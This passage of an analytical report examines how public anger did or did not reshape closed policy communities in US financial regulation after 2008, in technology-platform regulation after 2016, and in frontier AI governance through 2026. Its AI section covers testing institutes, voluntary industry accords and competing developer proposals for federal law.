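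*The Club Rules in Global Financial Governance*, another article by Tsingou, argues that the ideas for reform came from the same community that had shaped the rules before the crisis. The Volcker Rule, one of the toughest parts of Dodd-Frank, partly supports this. It restricts banks' investments in hedge funds and their proprietary trading, which is trading for their own profit instead of for customers. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, headed the Group of Thirty when it recommended limits on proprietary trading in January 2009.

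Volcker's plan had little support for most of that year, and Obama's own economic advisers resisted it. Public anger made the plan politically useful and gave Obama a reason to side with Volcker, a dissident within the policy community, over his own Treasury Secretary, even though voters had not designed the rule or asked for it by name.

The rule's supporters still needed 60 votes in the Senate. To win over Scott Brown, a newly elected Republican from Massachusetts, they let banks invest up to 3 per cent of their core capital in hedge funds and private equity funds.

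### Eight thousand letters and 450 contacts

Dodd-Frank left a great deal for regulators to decide. The Congressional Research Service counted 330 provisions that required or permitted them to write rules. The Volcker Rule was especially hard to put into practice because a bank that buys bonds to sell to customers looks much like one betting on their price, and the difference is mainly the trader's motive.

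In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Krawiec (2013) studied who tried to influence the regulators before they published a proposed rule in October 2011. She examined roughly 8,000 letters to the new council and the meeting logs of five agencies, which had begun publishing their contacts on Dodd-Frank. The title comes from a citizen's furious letter. The table combines some of her categories.

| Who took part | Letters | Average words per letter | Contacts with agencies |
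|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals using a form letter | 7,316 | About 240 | None |
| Individuals writing their own letter | 515 | 86 | None |
| Banks, asset managers and insurers | 34 | 2,685 | 351 |
| Financial trade groups, lobbyists and policy advisers | 26 | 4,027 | 33 |
| Law firms for the industry | None listed | – | 35 |
| Public interest, labour and research groups | 14 | 3,465 | 19 |
| Members of Congress | 7 | 2,651 | 10 |
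| Academics and public intellectuals | 12 | 1,522 | None listed separately |
| Paul Volcker and his staff | None listed | – | 2 |

A form letter from Public Citizen and other groups that wanted a strong rule accounted for 91 per cent of all the letters. The people who wrote their own were mostly angry about the economy and the bailouts, and one wrote only the word "regulate". Krawiec found little sign that these writers understood proprietary trading, so regulators who had to define it could learn almost nothing from them beyond the public's anger. The longest letter, at 19,500 words, came from a securities trade group.

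Financial firms and the groups and lawyers representing them accounted for 93 per cent of the contacts. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, while all the public interest groups, senators and others who might have argued the opposite case had 31 combined. These figures overstate the number of separate meetings because many firms could attend the same one, as when 27 financial institutions attended a single session at the SEC. But public interest groups also mostly attended in groups, while the chief executive of Goldman Sachs met the SEC's chairman and her senior staff with no other firm present.

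Krawiec had expected rival financial firms to disagree more. Hedge funds competed with the banks' trading desks and might have welcomed a strict rule, but they worried more about losing the banks as investors. The large institutional investors whom the rule was supposed to protect from conflicts of interest hardly took part.

The counts measure attempts to influence the rule, not success. The outsiders also improved with practice. In February 2012, Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests with some members experienced in finance, filed a 325-page letter on the proposed rule. That spring, JPMorgan disclosed a loss on London derivatives trades that it had described as a hedge, a way of reducing risk. The loss eventually exceeded $6 billion. When regulators approved the final rule in December 2013, they required banks to tie each hedge to specific, identifiable risks.

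Ziegler and Woolley (2016) conclude in *After Dodd-Frank* that small advocacy groups did significantly better against the financial industry than existing theories would predict, partly by keeping public attention on reform, but the effect faded. In 2019, regulators dropped a presumption that most positions a bank held for less than 60 days were proprietary trades, and the change drew far less public notice than the original rule had.

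### Rollback, and three failed banks

Dodd-Frank had also required banks to move many of their derivatives into separate subsidiaries, which could not rely on federal deposit insurance. Senator Blanche Lincoln of Arkansas had championed the idea while facing a challenge from the left in her party's primary. In December 2014, after she had lost her seat, Congress repealed most of the requirement in a spending bill needed to keep the government open. Citigroup's lobbyists had helped draft the language. Warren, by then a senator, publicly attacked the repeal, but few of her colleagues would risk a government shutdown over derivatives.

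The larger rollback came in May 2018, with support from Republicans and a minority of Democrats. Its sponsors presented the bill as relief for community banks. It did help small banks, but it also raised the asset threshold for automatic stricter federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with more than $100 billion in assets, but in 2019 it chose to relax many of those rules.

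Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive had asked Congress to raise the threshold. The bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023, after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. Signature Bank failed two days later, and First Republic in May. In its own review, the Federal Reserve blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers first, but also found that looser rules and less assertive supervision had made the problem worse. Stricter rules might not have stopped such a fast run.

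Congress did not restore the old threshold. Regulators had protected every depositor at the first two banks, including those with balances far above the insurance limit, so there were few ruined customers to lead a campaign. The matter went back to the specialists, who in July 2023 proposed a version of the latest Basel standards that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent overall.

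The banks then appealed to the public with television advertisements, some during football games, warning that the rules would make mortgages and small-business loans more expensive. German banks had used much the same argument against EU capital rules. Basis Point Insight's commentary *Can Global Banking Rules Survive In A Fractured World?* says the proposal became a "political football" in the 2024 election campaign. That September, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a version that would have raised capital requirements for the largest banks by about 9 per cent. Regulators had put neither version into force by the end of 2025.

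Regulators also made less use of other powers as they lost interest in them. The stability council named four large nonbank companies for stricter supervision, but none remained on its list by the end of 2018. It never named an asset manager. *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation* compares the regulation of banking and asset management between 2008 and 2018. James (2022) attributes the difference in strictness partly to regulators' own ideas about what financial regulation is for.

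### What happened to the Bureau

The Bureau had more organised defenders than any other part of Dodd-Frank. Nearly 90 groups wrote to Congress opposing a 2015 bill to replace its director with a five-member commission (Consumer Action, 2015). AFR, which its counsel described as a coalition of over 200 groups, was still testifying on the Bureau's behalf in 2019 (Jun, 2019). Some companies also came to rely on the Bureau. In 2023, mortgage bankers, home builders and estate agents warned the Supreme Court that throwing out the Bureau's mortgage rules would disrupt the housing market.

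But the Bureau had also become a partisan issue. Only three Republicans in each chamber had voted for the final Dodd-Frank bill, and Republican senators blocked Warren from becoming the Bureau's first director. In 2017, a Republican Congress overturned a rule that would have made it easier for customers to join together and sue financial companies. In 2020, the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the director at will.

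In May 2024, the Court upheld the Bureau's funding by seven votes to two. The ruling confirmed that Congress could lawfully fund an agency outside the yearly budget, but it did not oblige a director to ask for the money. The arrangement protected the Bureau from a hostile Congress much better than from its own director.

President Trump dismissed the director in February 2025. Russell Vought, his budget chief, took over, told staff to stop most work and declined the next instalment of funding. In April, the administration tried to dismiss about 1,500 of the Bureau's roughly 1,700 employees, but a federal judge blocked the move. In July, Congress cut the cap on the Bureau's funding by almost half in a budget bill that needed no Democratic votes.

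The administration next argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to fund the Bureau with. A judge rejected this at the end of December, and in January 2026 Vought requested money to keep the Bureau running. The full federal appeals court in Washington had meanwhile agreed to reconsider the planned dismissals. The Bureau therefore entered 2026 with most of its legal powers and staff, but its leaders did not want to use them.

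The consumer groups that defended the single director in 2015 had good reasons, because commissions can be slow and deadlock easily. But that design let one appointee halt most of the agency's work within days. A commission might have delayed this, although Trump also dismissed members of several commissions in 2025.

### A break reversed, or a circle that adapted?

One reading is that outsiders opened up financial regulation in 2010 and the industry later closed it again. The best evidence that outsiders opened it up is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which a weakly funded coalition created even though the bankers' lobby had set out to kill it. By early 2025, the Bureau said it had obtained about $21 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and other relief for consumers.

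The second half fits the Bureau less well. Bankers had attacked it for years, but in 2025 the president and his party did most of the damage, while parts of the mortgage industry had come to depend on its rules. This looks more like partisan sorting than a quiet return to the old closed policy community.

Tsingou argues instead that the policy community adapted and kept control of the main decisions. This reading explains the treatment of capital and systemic risk much better. Outsiders never controlled those decisions, so the community didn't need to win them back. Even after three large banks failed in 2023, the argument was mostly between regulators and banks.

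A closed policy community can change its mind and write stricter rules. According to the Federal Reserve, the largest American banks' common equity, the strongest form of capital, rose from 5.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5 per cent at the end of 2014. Specialists brought about much of this increase themselves after losses discredited their old models. A strict rule is therefore not always a victory for outsiders.

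Financial regulation as a whole is better described as adapting to the 2008 crisis than as opening up. The crisis did open up consumer lending, where Elizabeth Warren could make the issue familiar by comparing a mortgage to a toaster, and where the largest banks had less to lose. It hardly opened up decisions about how much capital those banks must hold, which matter more for preventing another crisis.

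## What did public anger at the technology platforms after 2016 change?

The public mood turned against Facebook, Google and Amazon, a change that journalists called the techlash. It led to years of congressional hearings but no broad federal law. After the 2008 crisis, Congress could give new tasks to regulators that had supervised banks for decades, but no American agency had a similar responsibility for these technology companies when the techlash began.

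### How far opinion moved

Three episodes drove the techlash. After the 2016 presidential election, Americans learned that Russian operatives had used fake accounts on Facebook and other platforms to reach millions of voters. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's campaign, had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom were only friends of someone who had taken a personality quiz. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal research, leaked by former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, suggesting that Facebook's Instagram app worsened body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. The company, which soon renamed itself Meta, objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems.

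The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71 per cent in 2015 to 50 per cent in 2019. But *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (Culpepper and Thelen 2020) cites an international survey in which 74 per cent of people trusted the technology sector in 2018, almost the same as in 2014 and more than trusted any other industry. Much of the anger was directed at Facebook. Just after the Cambridge Analytica story, 56 per cent of American adults named it as the technology company they trusted least, while 5 per cent named Google, which came second.

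Congress gave the platforms plenty of attention. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified for two days in April 2018, and at a Senate hearing in January 2024 he apologised to parents who blamed social media for harm to their children. Members introduced dozens of bills to change Section 230, the 1996 provision that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Only one became law, a 2018 measure on sex trafficking and prostitution.

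### Three attempts at a federal law

Congress came closest to passing a general privacy law in 2022, when a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill to limit the personal data companies could collect. The parties had argued for years over whether federal law should preempt state privacy laws, as Republicans generally wanted, and whether individuals should be able to sue, as Democrats wanted. The bill gave each side part of what it wanted. However, Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi feared it would weaken the law in California, her home state. Neither the full House nor the Senate voted on it. Cantwell helped write a new version in 2024, but House Republican leaders opposed it, and the House committee cancelled its vote. The Center for Democracy & Technology was still asking Congress for a general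 privacy law in August 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*.

The second attempt was a bill to restrict self-preferencing, in which a platform favours its own products, for instance by listing them above a rival's in search results. The bill passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, with support from both parties. Technology companies and their allies spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against it and warned that it could ruin popular services such as Amazon Prime. Some Democrats also feared that a platform could be sued for removing hate speech, on the grounds that the removal discriminated against a business. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, never scheduled a vote in the full Senate.

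The Kids Online Safety Act got further. Its Senate version would impose a duty of care, requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and sexual exploitation. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that House Republicans then tried at least three times in two years to rewrite the bill to win over their own members and protect it from legal challenges.

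On 29 June 2026, the House passed a package of children's safety measures by 267 votes to 117. It was the first time the full House had voted on the subject (The Next Web, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). The package left out the duty of care. Richard Blumenthal, who wrote the Senate bill with the Republican Marsha Blackburn, called it "a blank check to Mark Zuckerberg" (Lyn, *US House of Representatives announces bipartisan deal for kids online safety program*, 2026). Blackburn was meanwhile negotiating with the White House over a deal that would trade children's safety laws for federal preemption of some state AI rules.

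The Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own version on 5 August. Blackburn said it had 75 co-sponsors, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). Some civil-liberties groups opposed it, fearing that federal officials could use it to remove information about abortion or sexuality. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and campaigners soon urged them to pass legislation on social media, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that the old Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

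### The narrower laws that passed

Congress did pass several smaller laws during the same years.

| Law | What it did | How it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex-trafficking law, 2018 | Removed part of the Section 230 shield from sites that promote prostitution or knowingly assist sex trafficking | 388 to 25 in the House, 97 to 2 in the Senate |
| INFORM Consumers Act, 2022 | Made online marketplaces verify the identity of high-volume sellers | Inside a government spending bill |
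| Antitrust filing and venue laws, 2022 | Raised fees for reviewing the largest mergers and let states keep their antitrust cases in the courts they chose | Inside the same spending bill |
| TikTok law, 2024 | Required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell its American business or face a ban | Inside a foreign-aid package |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Made platforms remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | 409 to 2 in the House, without objection in the Senate |

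Each of these laws dealt with a specific problem that members of Congress could describe in a sentence, and none threatened the main business of a large American platform. Facebook endorsed the 2018 law, and Meta and Google supported the Take It Down Act. Three of the five also passed inside bills that Congress badly wanted to enact, so opponents had little chance of stopping them separately.

### Users as political allies

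Schattschneider expected the side that was winning in private to keep the public out. But Culpepper and the political scientist Kathleen Thelen argue that a large platform may want the public involved, because millions of people rely on its service every day and like it. They call the influence this gives the company platform power. Unlike influence gained through lobbying or threats to move jobs elsewhere, it comes from politicians' fear of angering users.

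Uber added a tab to its app that let passengers send city governments a complaint about proposed regulations. In American cities, it could present itself as a champion of choice against inefficient taxi companies. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions shifted the argument to tax evasion by drivers. A union's comic videos about "Poul Uberman" got more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Danes who might have wanted cheap rides as consumers began to think as citizens about the welfare state, and Uber lost the dispute.

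A platform's political support also depends on where its users vote. Airbnb's customers are mostly visitors, so most of them couldn't vote against the mayors of New York or Barcelona for restricting it. The company took its case to the European Commission, where it could claim to speak for travellers across Europe.

Culpepper and Thelen expect a platform to lose this protection when an issue sets its interests against its users', or when events lead people to think as citizens. The TikTok law is a good test because it came after they wrote. In March 2024, TikTok urged many of its roughly 170 million American users to call Congress. Callers overwhelmed some offices, but a House committee approved the bill that day, 50 to 0. Members saw the app as a threat to national security, and the calls may have strengthened that view. The users seem to have mattered more afterwards. President Trump, who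 credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, repeatedly delayed enforcement until a group of mainly non-Chinese investors took over the American business in January 2026.

### What the antitrust cases changed

The record in Congress makes the techlash look like an almost complete failure. On another view, change was slow and came mainly through courts, states and Europe. Culpepper and Thelen predicted something like this in their paper, first published in 2019. They expected courts and competition authorities to lead any lasting effort to restrain the platforms because consumers had less influence over those institutions.

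The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, during Trump's first term, and continued the case under President Biden. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. His remedy, announced in September 2025, was much milder than the government wanted. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep Chrome and continue paying for default placement. Both sides appealed in early 2026.

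In a second case, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegal monopolies in parts of the online advertising market. The government asked her to make Google sell its advertising exchange, and she heard final arguments on the remedy that November.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, sued Meta in December 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta won in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta currently had a monopoly, because Meta faced competition from TikTok and YouTube. The delay helped Meta, because the market had changed during the five years the case took. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

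The courts decided these cases on evidence about contracts and markets, so public anger can't explain their different results, though it may have encouraged officials to bring them. The courts did reach decisions on Google's conduct, while the full Senate never reached one on self-preferencing.

### States, attorneys general and juries

California passed a general privacy law in June 2018, three months after the Cambridge Analytica story. A property developer had gathered enough signatures to put a stricter version to a popular vote, and legislators passed a compromise within about a week so that he would withdraw his measure. Moving the issue to the states also opened new venues for the companies. About twenty states now have general privacy laws, but many followed a weaker model from Virginia that gives individuals no right to sue. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the Virginia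 bill.

State laws on children's use of social media ran into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. For example, California's legislature voted unanimously in 2022 to make platforms design their services with children in mind, but a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. NetChoice, a trade group for the platforms, brought that case and many like it. In 2024, the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to show are usually protected speech.

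Lawyers for injured users tried another way around these obstacles by suing over the design of the apps, including endless scrolling and videos that play automatically, and treating the apps as defective products. In the first such case to reach a verdict, a young woman in Los Angeles said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child. Because of Section 230, the judge told jurors to ignore the content she had watched, according to WPXI's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. In March 2026, the jurors found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million.

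The $6 million award was trivial for both companies. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes how the plaintiff's lawyer showed the jury a jar of M&Ms, each representing a billion dollars of the companies' value; the award was less than a hundredth of that amount. But thousands of similar claims were pending, and the judge later refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta and Google had promised to appeal.

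The jurors had to decide only whether negligence was a "substantial factor" in one woman's problems, so the verdict doesn't settle how much social media harms teenagers in general. Two of the twelve consistently disagreed with the others about liability.

In May, Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube settled the first school district case due for trial, brought by a district in Kentucky, on undisclosed terms. Fortune (2026) reported that about 1,200 similar cases remained. Another trial of Meta and Snap was beginning in Los Angeles on 28 October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction*.

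### The settlement with Meta

State attorneys general obtained the biggest changes. A bipartisan group began investigating Meta after the 2021 disclosures, and in October 2023, 42 attorneys general took legal action against the company. Their allegations included that Meta had designed addictive features and collected data on children under 13 without parental consent (*Miyares Joins 41 Attorney's General in Legal Action Against Meta*, The Roanoke Star, 2023). They relied on existing consumer-protection laws and a federal children's privacy law, so they didn't need Congress to pass a new one.

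The federal trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta settled with 47 states, and the judge approved the agreement the same day. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* puts the expected payment at $12.2 billion over ten years, or up to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, such as comparable obligations for other platforms. About $459 million of the settlement resolves state claims over Cambridge Analytica, more than eight years after that story broke.

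Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to change its apps. By default, users under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can relax these restrictions. Users under 18 will also be able to choose a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies.

The payments are small next to Meta's 2025 revenue, which Ortutay (2026) puts at $201 billion in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. At most, they come to $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of that revenue. Florida, whose attorney general called the sum "peanuts", stayed out of the settlement, as did Texas and New Mexico. New Mexico had already won a $375 million jury verdict and a further $567 million award against Meta.

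The design changes may matter more than the money, and they give Meta a reason to want the same rules for its competitors. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta's chief legal officer said success depended on all the other platforms following its lead. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers will drop to one hour.

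### Europe

The European Union regulated all three subjects that Congress got stuck on, and it started before the techlash. Its general privacy law was already moving through the European Parliament in 2013, amid heavy lobbying and little public interest. Then Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big platforms. Culpepper and Thelen report that the outcry helped strengthen the bill, which took effect in 2018.

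In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. By then, a 2022 EU law had banned the largest platforms from favouring their own products and services. Another 2022 law requires platforms to protect minors and reduce certain risks from their services.

European officials had an advantage in that most of the companies they were regulating were American, so few European politicians had to worry about harming a local employer. The Commission could also enforce the new laws itself. But enforcement has been slow and the penalties fairly small. In April 2025, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the 2022 competition law. The Trump administration has threatened tariffs over such rules. The laws alone are therefore a poor measure of how much Europe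 has changed the companies' behaviour.

### Why Congress stopped where it did

Platform power explains the self-preferencing bill fairly well, because opponents could tell voters that they might lose a service they liked. It explains the children's safety bill poorly, because many parents were angry with the platforms, and the 91 senators who voted for the bill clearly didn't expect users to punish them for it.

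Lobbying probably mattered in all three cases. Internet companies spent $50 million on lobbying in Washington in 2017, three times as much as in 2009, and they needed to persuade only a few leaders not to hold a vote. But the companies were not always united, and X and Apple endorsed the Senate's children's bill. Lobbying also could not make a judge ignore a lawsuit.

Congress's many veto points made each disagreement more damaging to a bill, but Congress still passed the Take It Down Act. European laws also need the agreement of several institutions. Free-speech rulings explain why states struggled to protect children and partly why House Republicans kept rewriting their bill. The rulings had much less to do with the failure of the privacy and self-preferencing bills.

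No agency was dedicated to regulating the platforms, so nobody could act on public anger without a new law. The FTC can punish unfair and deceptive practices, and in 2019 it fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy. Its powers to write general rules are much weaker, and it never finished the privacy rules it started work on in 2022. Senators from both parties proposed a new regulator for the platforms, but the proposal raised the same disputes about what the regulator should do.

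Disagreement about the remedy is the only explanation that fits all three bills well. Both parties could denounce Zuckerberg at the same hearing, but Democrats often wanted platforms to remove more harmful material, while many Republicans thought they already removed too much. Some of the disagreement may have been convenient, since a leader who wanted no law could blame a dispute over details.

Public attention had more effect where somebody already had the power to act. State attorneys general could turn the 2021 disclosures into an investigation and then a lawsuit, even though politicians in Washington could not agree on a bill. Culpepper and Thelen were right that courts would lead, but insulation from the public can't be the whole reason, because most attorneys general are elected and jurors are ordinary citizens. Another reason is that courts had to rule on the cases before them, while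 Congress could put off legislating.

However, a court can usually bind only the companies in the case. The settlement with Meta lasts ten years and imposes nothing on TikTok or YouTube unless they agree to similar terms. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) that only Congress could make the protections permanent and extend them to every platform.

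## Does a closed circle govern frontier AI?

The United States has no regulator dedicated to frontier AI either. Federal officials deal with the developers mainly through voluntary agreements, some of them confidential, and critics often describe the result as a club. Baumgartner and Jones's idea of a policy monopoly and the Marsh and Rhodes scale for comparing policy communities suggest four questions to ask about that description:

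- Are the members few, and do they stay the same?
- Do they alone have the power to decide?
- Does one widely accepted idea protect the arrangement?
- Can they keep other people out?

### Companies that stay, officials who leave

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. The group changes slowly. In July 2023, seven companies promised President Biden that they would have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts. Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) were among the six companies that signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026.

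Government institutes in Washington and London test some of these companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a chemical weapon. A few private organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, do the same. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, most recently as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

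People move between these organisations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Its testing team examined OpenAI's GPT-4 before release and later became METR. As Cooper (2024) reports in *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders*, the Commerce Department then made Christiano head of AI safety at its new institute. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the British institute, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025.

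American AI officials have changed much faster than the companies they deal with. According to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press report, the government hired a new director for the testing centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Collins (2026) reports in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, and Trump's two main AI advisers had also stepped down. Nobody in Washington has had as long to get to know the AI developers as Harold Cooley had with the sugar growers, although a new official may have to rely on the developers even more for information.

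### What the testers depend on

Government testers usually need a company's permission to examine an unreleased model. Sunak announced in November 2023 that leading developers had agreed to let governments do this, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had still not given the British institute pre-release access. Cooperation improved later that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August and the two institutes jointly tested models from both companies.

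Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements with the American centre in 2026, according to Jurnalul's Romanian news report *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. The centre said it had carried out about 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, but officials did not disclose which models they had tested or what the new agreements had changed.

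The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, points out that regulators struggle to recruit specialists because private companies pay more. So officials turn to industry for help with the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre and tried on about 30 frontier models. The questions concern techniques that people could use for good or harm. Meta owns 49 per cent of Scale, so a company with an interest in the results helped fund the test's developer.

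Private evaluators are in a weaker position still. A developer can limit what they see or stop using them.

This resembles the exchange of information for influence that Cairney described. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that industries are especially likely to capture their regulators when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. But some of the secrecy is innocent. Scale, for example, kept its chemistry questions private because developers could otherwise train their models on them, which would make the results worthless.

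### The June 2026 release decisions

Anthropic released two powerful models, Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5, in early June 2026. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) reports that, within days, the administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

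The government lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. When Bailey wrote in July, it had not officially explained why it had imposed them or what had changed. Anonymous officials said that Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but Bailey says less capable models available since October 2025 had the same weakness.

The episode is evidence of a closed process, since users, Congress and other developers could not see the reasons for the decision or challenge them. It is poor evidence of an iron triangle, an alliance that is supposed to protect its members, because officials imposed a costly restriction on one of the leading developers with almost no warning.

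No single body has exclusive power over frontier AI, and control is far less concentrated than it was for atomic energy in the 1950s. The Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development* lists several groups of officials whose decisions affect how companies develop AI. Some control exports of advanced chips, others buy AI for the armed forces, and others grant permits for data centres. In one such decision, the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The essay finds no common strategy behind these decisions.

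Scattered authority doesn't necessarily weaken an industry, as Cater saw with the oil companies. The White House also seems to be centralising control. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". By November, officials had asked staff at the testing centre to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might suppress findings the industry disliked, while others thought the move could bring the centre more money and attention.

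### The White House accord

In June, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished the testing framework by the beginning of August and would discuss it with "industry partners", according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still confidential in September, and that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the White House to release the framework.

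On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Vice-President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The document is one page long and entirely voluntary. Each company promised four layers of checks:

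1. Internal controls on a model's dangerous abilities, including controls to stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Each company chooses its own outsiders for the third layer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method and will meet regularly to set the standards themselves. The accord does allow that the measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

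Officials met the six companies again on 3 December to agree on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also said they would aim to have their board committees meet by then. Setting dates is an improvement, but the same officials and companies that negotiated the accord set them, and the accord contains no penalty for missing them.

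### Developers write their own proposals

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require the government's centre to test frontier models before release. But Khan explains that the centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. A centre with little money would therefore have little power. OpenAI also proposed that the centre develop its testing methods with the companies, even though there is no accepted way to measure some of the most important risks, such as people losing control of an AI system.

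Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a much stricter system, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Both proposals make the developers central to the debate, and Congress would have trouble writing either law without their help. But members of a policy monopoly normally need to agree on roughly what the government should do, and these proposals differ on the major question of whether it can stop a product from going on sale. The dispute has also reached elections, where Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are funding opposing political groups.

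### A race with China, or a danger to everyone?

The idea that best protects the present arrangement is that America must beat China to more advanced AI and regulation would slow the country down. A related argument is that only the people who build the models understand them well enough to make the rules. Both arguments resemble the old case for leaving nuclear power to the atomic experts.

But developers have also helped spread the opposite message. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI think "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two months earlier, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support an international effort to find ways to control the pace of AI development. Outside the companies, leading researchers disagree publicly about whether AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton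 and Yoshua Bengio think it could, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, has dismissed the idea. Members of a closed policy community are supposed to settle such arguments among themselves.

Voters have not accepted a reassuring image either. In a CBS News poll, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately.

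Fear doesn't always bring more people into a policy debate, though. Fishermen, state officials and neighbours all had reasons to get involved when people began to worry about nuclear reactors. But if the main worry is that an AI model will help someone build a biological weapon, officials can reasonably claim that much of the discussion has to be secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security was overshadowing consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's blueprint, which defines safety in terms of catastrophes and leaves out fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. In her view, this definition makes the big developers "indispensable partners rather than regulated parties".

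### Who gets into the room

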